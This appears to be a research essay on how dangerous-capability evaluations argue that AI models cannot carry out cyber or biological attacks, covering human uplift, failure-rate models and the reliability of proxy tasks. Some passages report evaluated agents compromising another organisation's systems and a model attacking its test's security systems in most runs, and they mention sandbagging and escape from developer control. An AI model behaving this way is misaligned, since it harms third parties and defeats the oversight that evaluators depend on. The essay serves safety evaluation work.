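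The written questions and the practical steps have no single order of difficulty. Specialists answer 22% of the VCT questions in their own fields, while 55% of beginners learned to grow cells without AI. Growing cells is therefore easier by the share of people who succeed, but answering a question takes several weeks less. A claim that one is easier than the other, and therefore a fair proxy for it, depends on which measure the evaluator picks. Giving the same novices both the written questions and the laboratory tasks would put success rates on one scale, but most novices would presumably get nearly every question wrong, so their scores would hardly help predict how they would do at the bench.

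Someone who can't grow cells even with a model's help can't complete a project that requires growing cells, however well the model answers questions, unless someone else does that step for them. Evaluators can find out whether people can grow cells with a model's help by watching them try. As with defended and undefended networks, this inference doesn't require ranking tasks.

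## Attacks made of many steps, and what human help changes

Real attacks usually take many steps. A thief who wants a company's customer records has to learn about its network, find a weakness, write or buy malicious software, get it onto a machine and copy the records out without anyone noticing. This suggests a simpler inability argument than the one in the first section. If every step is necessary, a model that can't do one of them can't carry out the attack.

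The argument doesn't need premise 2, because the evaluator tests a step of the attack itself, or a close copy, and infers nothing about harder tasks. Goemans and colleagues use it in their cyberattack example, which has one set of challenges for finding a vulnerability and another for exploiting it. They want each set to be good enough that a low score on it would rule the attack out. Whether a low score does rule it out depends mostly on who else could do the step the model fails.

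### Ten steps, one of them easy for people

Suppose an attack requires ten steps. Nine are hard for people, but the model passes each 95% of the time. The other is easy for people, but the model passes it only 5% of the time, perhaps because it involves something like the drifting advertisement that caused agents to fail in OSWorld 2.0. If the steps are independent, the model alone completes the attack with probability 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or about 3%.

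If a person does the easy step instead and passes it 95% of the time, the probability that the whole attack succeeds rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That is 19 times the probability without the person's help.

More generally, let *p* be the model's chance of passing a step and *q* the person's. The model alone succeeds with a probability equal to the product of all the *p*s. If whichever of them is better at each step does it, the pair's probability of success is the product of the larger of *p* and *q* at each step. So a step the model is bad at protects against the pair only if the person is bad at it too.

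Another attack might have nine steps that the model and the person each pass 95% of the time, and one step, hard for people, that each passes only 5% of the time. The model alone again succeeds about 3% of the time, but here the person can't raise that rate.

| | Model fails a step that is easy for people | Model fails a step that is hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Person alone** | About 1 in 2 million | 3% |
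| **Model alone** | 3% | 3% |
| **Person with the model** | 60% | 3% |

(The top left figure assumes that the person passes each of the nine hard steps 20% of the time.)

An evaluator who ran only the model would get the same result for both attacks. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone and people with the model. Besides uplift, they define a synergy ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI), which divides the pair's result by the better of the two results alone. S is 19 for the attack on the left and 1 for the other.

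A model's failure on a step that people find easy gives little protection against misuse, because the person misusing the model can do that step. It gives more protection against a model acting alone, such as one that has escaped its developer's control. Failure on a step that people find hard is stronger evidence of safety because it is evidence against both threats. An attacker who can't do the step can't get that ability from the model either, whether or not the failure helps predict which other steps the model would fail.

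"Hard for people" has to mean hard for the assumed attacker. An experienced hacker may easily complete a step that would stop a data analyst, so a model's failure at that step protects against the analyst but not the hacker. Similarly, growing cells is routine for a biologist, but it stopped nearly half of the unaided beginners in the novice trial.

The 60% estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that the person knows which step to take over and passes on the model's work without damaging it. If the person has a 5% chance of spoiling each of the model's nine contributions, the probability of success falls to 38%. That is still 12 times the model's chance alone, but more frequent errors could remove most of the advantage.

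#### Testing the person and the model together

Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to test agents as well as people assisted by a model, even for misuse, because a technically skilled attacker could achieve more by building an agent than by chatting with the model. They leave attacks by AI systems acting on their own to future work, so their template covers only misuse by people, where a model's failure on an easy step matters least.

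Asking experts is a cheaper way to assess a person working with a model. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a two-hour workshop in which experts considered five hacking challenges from Cybench. For each challenge, they estimated the probability that a malicious person using a language model would succeed in creating malware, if that challenge were the hardest the model could solve. The organisers told them that the person would succeed 25% of the time without a model.

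The question is rightly about what the person can do with help, but asking for the hardest task a model can solve assumes that one point on a difficulty scale describes the model's abilities. The model in the ten-step example solves nine very hard tasks and fails an easy one, so its hardest solved task gives no information about the step that the person needs to supply. Experts who took the question literally might assume that the model could do every easier task, and not consider whether this particular person could do the step it fails.

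### Retries, tools and other routes

The ten-step calculation multiplies the probabilities, which is correct only if the steps are independent. A model that misunderstands the target at the start may fail several later steps for the same reason. But dependence hardly changes the conclusions. A model that has one try at each step can't complete the attack more often than it passes its worst step, so it succeeds at most 5% of the time. With the person's help, the attack succeeds between 50% and 95% of the time. The lower figure applies if no two steps ever fail in the same attempt, and the higher if they always fail together.

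Retries matter much more. If the model can keep trying the 5% step without losing its progress, and each try is independent, it has a better than even chance of passing that step within 14 tries and a 95% chance within 59. Finishing the whole attack would take about 30 tries on average across all ten steps. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning and the 5% step comes last, the average rises to about 255.

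Real retries are less useful than this, because repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way, as they did on METR's software tasks. If the model passes 5% of the time because it reliably handles one target in twenty, trying the same target again won't help, although moving to another target might. Models have also become better at recovering from mistakes within an attempt. Kwa and colleagues compared transcripts of failed runs and found that a newer model was much more likely than GPT-4 to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action.

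#### What forty failures can prove

Evaluators often divide a long task into milestones and start the model from a prepared position at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines how much safety such a test can establish if the model fails every time. Its example is a published Google DeepMind test in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten unaided runs at each of a task's four milestones.

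If the model really had an 8.8% chance at each milestone, it would still fail all 40 runs 2.5% of the time. At 97.5% confidence, the test therefore can't rule out success rates of about that size. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then calculated how many tries at individual milestones the model could make in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The answer depends on what a failure costs:

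- If every failure sends the model back to the start, it can make at least 169 tries, because it has to pass all four milestones in a row.
- If the model keeps its progress, it can make only 10. It then needs just four successes in total, and at 8.8% per try it gets them within 10 tries about 0.8% of the time and within 11 tries about 1.2% of the time.

The same 40 failures are therefore reassuring about one kind of attack but give almost no reassurance about another, and the target determines which kind an attack is. An intruder in a network that nobody monitors, like the one in AISI's 32-step range, keeps whatever access they have gained. On a defended network, a clumsy attempt might set off an alarm and make the intruder lose all of their access.

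Both limits rest on assumptions that the test can't check. They assume that the prepared positions are no harder for the model than those it would reach by itself, and that the model doesn't get better as it goes along. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research which found that estimates built from milestones can understate how often models complete the whole task. The limits also assume that no hidden factor affects all the tries. If every try succeeds when an unknown factor is present and fails when it is absent, and the factor is present 5% of the time, a model passes two milestones 5% of the time, but multiplying the two rates gives 0.25%.

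#### Replacing or avoiding the step

A tool can sometimes do what the person did in the ten-step example. An ad blocker would remove the drifting advertisement, and ordinary laboratory software finds the stretch of DNA that a model misreads. If a tool passes the step 95% of the time, the model's chance of completing all ten steps rises to 60% without human help. Steps that are easy for people but hard for models are good candidates for such tools, because they also get in the way of customers who want agents for legitimate work.

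An attacker may also be able to avoid the step. Suppose another route to the same target has twelve steps, and the model passes each 90% of the time. It would succeed about 28% of the time, compared with 3% on the original route. A human attacker would probably ignore the second route if all twelve steps were slow and tedious. Evaluators who base their list on past attacks could miss it too, because people chose the routes in those attacks to suit their own abilities.

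Even a model acting alone may be able to pay a person for help. If the model in the ten-step example finds someone willing half the time, and that person passes the easy step 95% of the time, the attack succeeds about 30% of the time. A developer who relies on a failed easy step to rule out harm by an autonomous model therefore has to show that the model couldn't hire anyone, or that the step can't be handed over. Solving a puzzle on a website is easy to hand over, but noticing that a plan has gone wrong is much harder, because the model first has to notice that it needs help.

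### Ord's half-life

The ten-step example gives each step its own probability. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a much simpler description of long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

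p = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the human time, as before, and h is the 50% time horizon, which becomes the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes a day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time, because it has to succeed on both days.

The formula also predicts an agent's horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR had measured horizons of 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord thought this was close enough to the predicted third, given the noise in the data. His formula fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

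Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents fail long tasks because these are chains of smaller tasks, where failing any one fails the whole, and because agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, though he noted that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

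#### What it predicts about long attacks

If Ord's account were right, it would greatly strengthen inability arguments about long attacks, because success rates would collapse soon after the horizon. But he has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

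When k is 1, this is the half-life formula. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. (The 0.6 has no connection with the slope b of METR's curve, which happens to have a similar value.)

For a model with a four-hour horizon, the three curves predict:

| Human time | Half-life | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, b = 0.6 |
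|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 64 hours | About 1 in 65,000 | 3% | 8% |

The curves nearly agree on short tasks but differ widely on a 64-hour attack. The half-life formula gives the model almost no chance of success, while METR's curve gives it a one in twelve chance. Ord reports that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but he slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He also warns that the 99% horizons of the two curves differ by a factor of 20. An evaluator who wants to rule out a long attack has the same problem, because the answer depends on which curve they use and the data don't show which one is right.

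Zhao argues that the failure rate may only appear to fall because the average mixes tasks with different constant failure rates. Suppose that, for a particular model, half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The average success rate would be 73% on one-hour tasks, 25% on 16-hour tasks and 3% on 64-hour tasks, which is close to the Weibull column. Each task's failure rate is constant, but the model's successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the type with the longer half-life. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. A mixture of constant failure rates can reproduce METR's curve exactly if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it was for most models.

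Zhao's comparison of repeated runs, described earlier, leaned towards a rising failure rate for the strongest models and did not clearly show a falling one for any model. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that failures become more frequent as a task goes on, and that success can collapse within 16 steps when agents direct themselves. But its projections are hard to interpret. It gives an average reliability of 61% per step but projects 42% success over eight steps and 24% over a hundred, whereas multiplying 61% by itself eight times gives 2%. Such numbers could again come from averaging over a mixture of agents with very different reliability.

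For inability arguments, the mixture of attack types matters more than whether the failure rate rises or falls. In an example like Zhao's, an attack that takes a person 64 hours is out of reach if it belongs to the first type but has about a 6% chance of success if it belongs to the second, so the 3% average is wrong for both types.

#### Where jagged profiles break it

For a model with uneven abilities, it matters how a job is divided into tasks. Ord's formula ignores this because it treats all human minutes alike, so it gives the same result for one 60-minute task as for a 20-minute task and forty one-minute tasks.

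Suppose that each of the nine hard steps in the ten-step example takes a person four hours, and that the easy step takes five minutes. The whole attack takes a person just over 36 hours, and the model completes it 3% of the time. Fitting Ord's formula to this result gives a half-life of about seven hours. The formula would then predict that the model passes each four-hour step 68% of the time and the five-minute step 99% of the time, but the true rates are 95% and 5%.

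Ord's formula is most wrong when a person helps. If a person does five minutes of the work in a 36-hour attack, the success rate can rise from 3% to about 60%, when nearly all of the risk of failure was in those five minutes. The formula predicts that the rate would stay at 3%, so an evaluator who relied on it would badly underestimate the effect of a small amount of human help.

Ord knew of this weakness and said it was unknown whether his formula would fit tasks outside METR's collection. The formula is most likely to work for attacks whose steps are all similar, so that no single step accounts for most of the failures. METR's tidy software tasks fit that description better than an attack that also involves phone calls or a physical delivery.

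### Which phases cost people most

If failure on a step that is hard for people is the stronger evidence, evaluators need to know which steps those are. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a method for identifying them in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattack is that it could greatly reduce the time and effort needed for the most demanding parts of an attack. For example, finding an unknown flaw in software can take an expert months, which keeps that kind of attack out of most criminals' reach.

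They divide an attack into the seven phases of a standard model, the cyberattack chain. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares the malicious software or other means of attack (weaponisation), gets it to the target (delivery), uses a weakness to break in (exploitation), establishes a lasting presence (installation), controls the compromised machines from outside (command and control), and carries out the purpose of the attack (actions on objectives).

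Ten of Google's offensive security experts then estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. Each expert took two attacks and estimated a range of days of work and direct expenses for every phase. They assumed that a typical cyber expert at Google would do the work without AI. They reviewed each other's estimates and could revise their own. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called any phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

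| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

With only 13 attacks, one case can change an average a lot. Leaving out SolarWinds, the 2020 espionage campaign, lowered the average cost of the last phase from $525,000 to $16,500.

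Rodriguez and colleagues use human cost to decide in which phases a model's help would be worth most, and then test models on the skills those phases need. Unlike premise 2, this doesn't assume that a phase that is expensive for people is hard for models. It is a good way to choose tests for misuse, because a model that did installation perfectly but nothing else would save an attacker 3% of the cost on average, while one that made weaponisation free would save 36%.

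These cost shares describe a professional, who can complete every phase given enough time. A beginner may be unable to do exploitation at all, so it could stop them even though it accounts for just 10% of an expert's cost. Estimating the same costs for less skilled attackers would show whether their bottlenecks are in the same phases.

Bottlenecks can also move. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as AI changes the cost of each phase, and they compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods used to measure inflation. A basket that is never updated overstates the rise in the cost of living, because shoppers switch to whatever has become cheaper. Similarly, a fixed set of past attacks would overstate what an attack costs someone with a good model, who could switch to a kind of attack that used to be too expensive. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their set.

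Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which later models have overtaken. It solved 11 of 50 unpublished hacking challenges, including 4 of the 8 that experts rated easy, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Success fell as the difficulty for people rose, but it didn't closely follow the cost of the attack phases. The model solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and 30% of those on developing malware, but only about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. For people, exploitation costs much less than weaponisation, which includes much of the work of developing malware. These percentages are imprecise, since the exploitation figure fits one solved challenge out of 16. They concluded at the time that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities.

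If a model acts alone, ranking the phases of an attack by how much effort they take humans could lead evaluators to choose the wrong tests. Installation takes a professional the least effort, but the model might get stuck there, and the attack would then fail however well the model did the phases that are harder for people. To argue that the model can't attack on its own, an evaluator would have to test it on every phase, including the ones that human attackers don't worry about.

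## What an inability claim can rest on besides human difficulty

An evaluator who tests a model on every phase of an attack doesn't need to assume that the same tasks are hard for people and models. Few evaluators can test everything, so most inability arguments still rely on comparing a proxy task with a threat task at some point. Several methods make that comparison depend less on premise 2, but each takes extra effort and relies on its own assumptions.

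### A wide margin between proxy and threat task

The simplest remedy is to choose a proxy that is very much easier for people than the threat task. How much easier it has to be depends on how far individual tasks stray from the trend. Suppose a task's difficulty for a model, measured in doublings of human time, equals log2(t) plus a random departure with a standard deviation of σ. If the threat task takes people R times as long as the proxy, the chance that it is nevertheless easier for the model is

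Φ(−log2(R) / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. The √2 is there because both tasks can depart from the trend.

If σ is two doublings, or a factor of four in human time, a threat task that takes eight times as long as the proxy is three doublings higher on the trend. Dividing 3 by 2√2 gives 1.06, which corresponds to a 14% chance of an inversion. At 64 times the length, the chance falls to about 2%.

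| Length of threat task relative to proxy | Chance that the threat task is easier for the model, σ = 2 | The same, σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 36% | 43% |
| 8 times | 14% | 30% |
| 64 times | 2% | 14% |
| 512 times | Less than 0.1% | 6% |

The spread of two doublings is an assumption. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the spread for METR's software tasks and let it vary with human time, but they show it only as a band on a graph and give no numbers. The 2.3 doublings calculated earlier for METR's original tasks would raise the 14% chance of an inversion to 18% and the 2% chance to 3%. In other fields the spread may be much wider. Mertens and colleagues found a slope for office work only a quarter as steep as for software. If the odds of success vary as much among office tasks as among software tasks, σ would be eight doublings, and a 64-fold margin would still leave a 30% chance of an inversion.

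The table also assumes that the evaluator chose the proxy before seeing any results. If the evaluator tries ten proxies of equal length and bases the argument on the one that was hardest for the model, that proxy is probably about three doublings harder than its human time suggests, which cancels an eightfold margin. The threat task would then be easier for the model than the proxy about half the time, and even with a 64-fold margin about one time in ten. Developers can avoid this by reporting every proxy and comparing the threat task with their average. With many proxies, the differences between their actual and predicted difficulty average out, and an eightfold margin leaves a 7% chance that the threat task is easier for the model than the average proxy.

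Wide margins between proxy and threat task are hardest to get for the most capable models, which matter most. With a single proxy and σ at two doublings, the threat task must take a person nearly 100 times as long as the proxy to reduce the chance of an inversion to 1%. If the threat task takes a person 40 hours, the proxy would have to take about 25 minutes. A model with a 12-hour time horizon would pass about 95% of 25-minute tasks, so the evaluator would have almost no failures to support an inability claim.

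The most serious objection is still that departures from the trend are not always random. If a model fails the proxy because of a general weakness that doesn't matter for the threat task, even a very wide margin may hardly help.

### Testing the steps themselves

Evaluators can avoid relying on human difficulty by testing the model on each step of the threat, or on a close copy, but many steps are too dangerous or illegal to test. Evaluators can build practice systems for cyberattacks, but realistic tests can still cause real damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how agents running a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym compromised another organisation's systems. In a later test, GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which OpenAI then had to start reporting to its maintainers.

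The strongest objection is that a threat can have many targets and an evaluator can test only some of them. Suppose a model can break into one well-protected system in ten. If an evaluator tested it on two randomly chosen systems, it would fail on both 81% of the time. To rule out a one-in-ten success rate with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need to see it fail on 29 systems. Expert testers would have to prepare each one and confirm that the model had a fair chance.

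Direct tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A single working attack on a hardened system proves that the model can carry one out at least sometimes. If the model fails, it might still have succeeded against another target, by another route, or with better tools.

### Ranking tasks by their difficulty for models

Evaluators could use item-response theory to measure how hard a task is for models, instead of measuring how long it takes humans. Liu and colleagues showed that this doesn't require every model to attempt every task. They got a stable ranking with results for only 51% of the possible pairs of model and task.

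Such a ranking lets evaluators test premise 2 directly on pairs of safe tasks. If they want to use task A as a proxy for the harder task B, they can check whether any model has passed B while failing A. Twenty models that all learned A before B would be much better evidence for the proxy than the fact that B takes people longer. This takes little work, because developers already have results from many models on many benchmarks.

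The method fails for the tasks that inability arguments are about. If no model has attempted the threat task, there are no results for estimating its difficulty. If every model has attempted it and failed, as with the Cybench challenges that Liu and colleagues left out, the estimate has no upper limit. The task could be slightly too hard for today's best model, or too hard for any future model.

One way around this is to predict a new task's difficulty from its features. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor by Ge and colleagues that does this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The predictor was trained on some of the problems and then predicted agents' results on others before any agent had tried them. Its AUROC was 0.841, meaning that it gives a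 randomly chosen failed attempt a higher risk of failure than a randomly chosen successful one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that used only the text of the problem scored 0.786.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied whether a monitor can detect during an attempt that it is going badly. They found that most of the apparent skill of such monitors comes from identifying which tasks are hard. In their example, an agent solved one problem nine times out of ten and another only once in ten. A predictor given only these two rates would score 0.900 across all 20 attempts, but within either problem it would do no better than chance. Relying on task difficulty is a serious flaw in a monitor, but an inability argument needs exactly this kind of information about tasks.

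But a score of 0.841 still puts about one pair in six in the wrong order, roughly as often as an eightfold margin would. The predictor also learned from problems in the same benchmark, and nobody can check its predictions for a bioweapon or an attack on a power grid in the same way. Companies may also train their next model on something that makes a previously hard type of task easy. A predictor that had learned only from Claude Opus 4.6's predecessors would not have predicted its sudden success at optimisation problems in RE-Bench.

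### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

All the methods so far put tasks on a single scale of difficulty, which works badly for a model with uneven abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, which rates each task on 18 scales covering demands such as reasoning and knowledge. A language model assigns the ratings using written rubrics, which makes it practical to rate thousands of questions. Comparing the ratings with a model's results gives a profile of the levels that model can handle on each scale. In tests of 15 language models on 63 tasks, the profiles predicted success on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks better than the alternatives tested.

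To see how this could help, go back to the agent that solved hour-long programming problems and botched a party. Suppose we rate both jobs from 0 to 5 on two invented scales, formal reasoning and keeping track of other people's plans:

| | Formal reasoning | Tracking people's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problem | 4 | 1 |
| Simple party | 1 | 3 |
| Agent's ability | 4 | 2 |

The agent meets both demands of the programming problem but falls short on the party's second demand, tracking plans. Its failure at the party is evidence only about that ability, so an evaluator with these ratings wouldn't conclude that the agent can't program.

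Evaluators could rate a threat task on each scale from a description, without anyone attempting it. They would still need a much weaker version of premise 2, that a task gets harder for the model as the demand on any one scale rises. They could check this on safe tasks, one scale at a time. Vaccaro and colleagues propose something similar for choosing proxies. They would place tasks in a common space with several dimensions, measure how similar the proxy and the threat task are, and require the proxy to predict results on nearby tasks before using it for distant ones.

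The main objection is that the scales can reveal only the weaknesses their designers thought of. Without a scale for acting on a moving screen, they would miss the difficulty posed by the drifting advertisement in OSWorld 2.0. The rubrics also describe demands as people understand them, so each scale still partly reflects human difficulty. And the 63 tasks came from existing benchmarks, whereas a threat task may take weeks and change as the attacker learns more. Rating that whole task at level 4 for reasoning could hide a decisive step that needs level 5.

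### Trials of people working with the model

Trials with volunteers take account of human help, which made a large difference in the ten-step attack. Vaccaro and colleagues list five conditions that could increase uplift: people's familiarity with the model, their tools and workflows, the model's computing power, whether the model has had specialised training, and whether people can learn from repeated use. Even if each had only two settings, there would be 32 combinations, so a trial can cover only a few.

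Trials also take many people and a lot of time. In the virus-making trial, 6.6% of the people who had only the internet completed the core sequence. At that rate, a trial with the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend needs about 53 people per group to detect a fivefold uplift. Detecting a doubling takes about 530 per group, or more than a thousand beginners working in laboratories for eight weeks. By the time such a trial ends, the company has probably released a stronger model.

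The more fundamental problem is that the volunteers also work on proxies. They make a harmless virus or attack a practice network, and the evaluator has to infer how they would do on the real task. That inference relies on the version of premise 2 about assisted people, which the virus-making trial supported only weakly. This version is more plausible than the original because people can make up for many of the model's odd weaknesses. Trials also give little information about a model acting without a person.

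### Five questions about a proxy suite

Evaluators who keep using human time can at least check whether it suits their tasks. Nguyen and Fithian offer a checklist for any benchmark that expresses AI ability on an outside scale, such as human time. Here are its five questions, in simpler words, applied to a set of capture-the-flag challenges that stands in for an attack on a defended company network:

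| Question | Answer for the hacking challenges |
|---|---|
| Do the tasks represent the real ones? | Only partly. Most test a single skill, and nobody defends the target. |
| Is one number for ability and one for difficulty enough to describe the results? | Uncertain. An early Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed better at avoiding detection than at exploiting weaknesses, but it solved few challenges. |
| Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and is it accurate? | Often not. Some times come from the fastest team in a contest, some from timed professionals and some from estimates. |
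| Does human time predict which tasks models fail? | Moderately well, for tasks of up to a few hours. |
| Does each doubling of human time add the same difficulty? | Unknown for long tasks. AISI has only six above eight hours, and the best models pass them all. |

Nguyen and Fithian assumed that METR's suite passes on the first three questions and examined the last two. An inability argument can't rest on that assumption. The first question is the hardest to answer, because evaluators have to compare the proxies with a threat task that they may never have seen anyone complete. If the answer to the second is no, it may be better to use several scales, as in ADeLe. The answer to the fifth affects how large a safe margin is, because an eightfold margin gives almost no protection in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's tasks.

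If the time humans take on a task doesn't predict whether models fail it, evaluators may need another measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian point out that when the curve of model success against human time is flat and the spread is large, difficulty for models may be hard to predict in that field, or human time may be the wrong predictor. They suggest that for robots, the best measure may be something other than human time.

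### Surprising failures on easy tasks

A model with a 12-hour time horizon should pass a five-minute software task about 99% of the time. If it fails several times in a row, something other than the task's length must be responsible, and evaluators should check the elicitation before they judge the model's ability. They can read the transcripts to see whether the model refused, ran out of tokens, lost its notes or lacked a tool that any attacker would have. All of these caused misleading failures in the tests described above.

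Transcripts can also show that the model wasn't working on the task. OpenAI built a simulation from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without OpenAI's product safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests. An evaluator who counted these attempts as ordinary failures would learn little about whether the model could have solved the task. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that a model might deliberately underperform in tests to hide what it can do.

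If the failure remains after these checks, the task is probably a poor proxy, though it may still be useful as a direct test of a step that the assumed attacker couldn't do either.

### How developers word their claims

Recent statements from OpenAI and Anthropic show two ways of handling uncertainty about a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical. A model reaches this level if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. OpenAI cited internal evaluations from the preceding few days and expert assessments, but gave no scores.

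OpenAI didn't need premise 2 for this statement, because it inferred nothing from a failed test. It treated the lack of a convincing inability argument as a reason for caution, tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. This policy reduces the risk of false reassurance but leads to more false alarms, which slow development. This alarm was justified by OpenAI's own standard, since the company placed Astra at Critical 25 days later.

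The evidence for the later decision was mostly direct. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have been trained on the test material, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

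OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites no human baseline and no estimate of how long the attacks would take a person. Human difficulty mattered only in choosing the targets, which were hardened systems, designed by their makers to be difficult to attack. The card qualifies its conclusion with the phrase "with the right tools and access", which makes sense for a claim of ability, but a claim of inability would have to cover every set of tools an attacker might use.

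OpenAI still makes ordinary inability claims in other fields. The system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training for biology, reports that the model's biology and chemistry results met the High threshold "while falling below the threshold for Critical". This claim is much more definite than "cannot rule out", so the tests behind it need to support a stronger conclusion.

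Anthropic's judgement on 1 September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 "falls short" of CB-2 lies between the two, because the company admitted some uncertainty. The threshold depends on human difficulty, since it concerns scarce experts. But using their scarcity to decide which ability would be dangerous does not require premise 2, which is needed when their scarcity is used to predict what a model will fail.

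Anthropic relied partly on automated tasks but mostly on people who tested the model. These testers found that it still fell short in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. If an attacker lacks these abilities and the model can't supply them, the failure is relevant whether or not other tasks have the same order of difficulty for models as for people. But the conclusion depends on the opinions of a few experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

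The automated tasks depend more on premise 2. In one, the model had to predict and design RNA sequences, and in another it had to predict whether altered versions of a virus's protein shell would still package genetic material. These are safe, self-contained parts of biological design, so concluding from a modest score that a model couldn't help develop a new weapon means assuming that the weapon work is harder for the model too. The scores may also reflect limited elicitation. In the RNA task, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, worth about $50 at list prices. A state-backed team could spend far more, so Anthropic could strengthen its claim by showing how the score changes with a larger budget.
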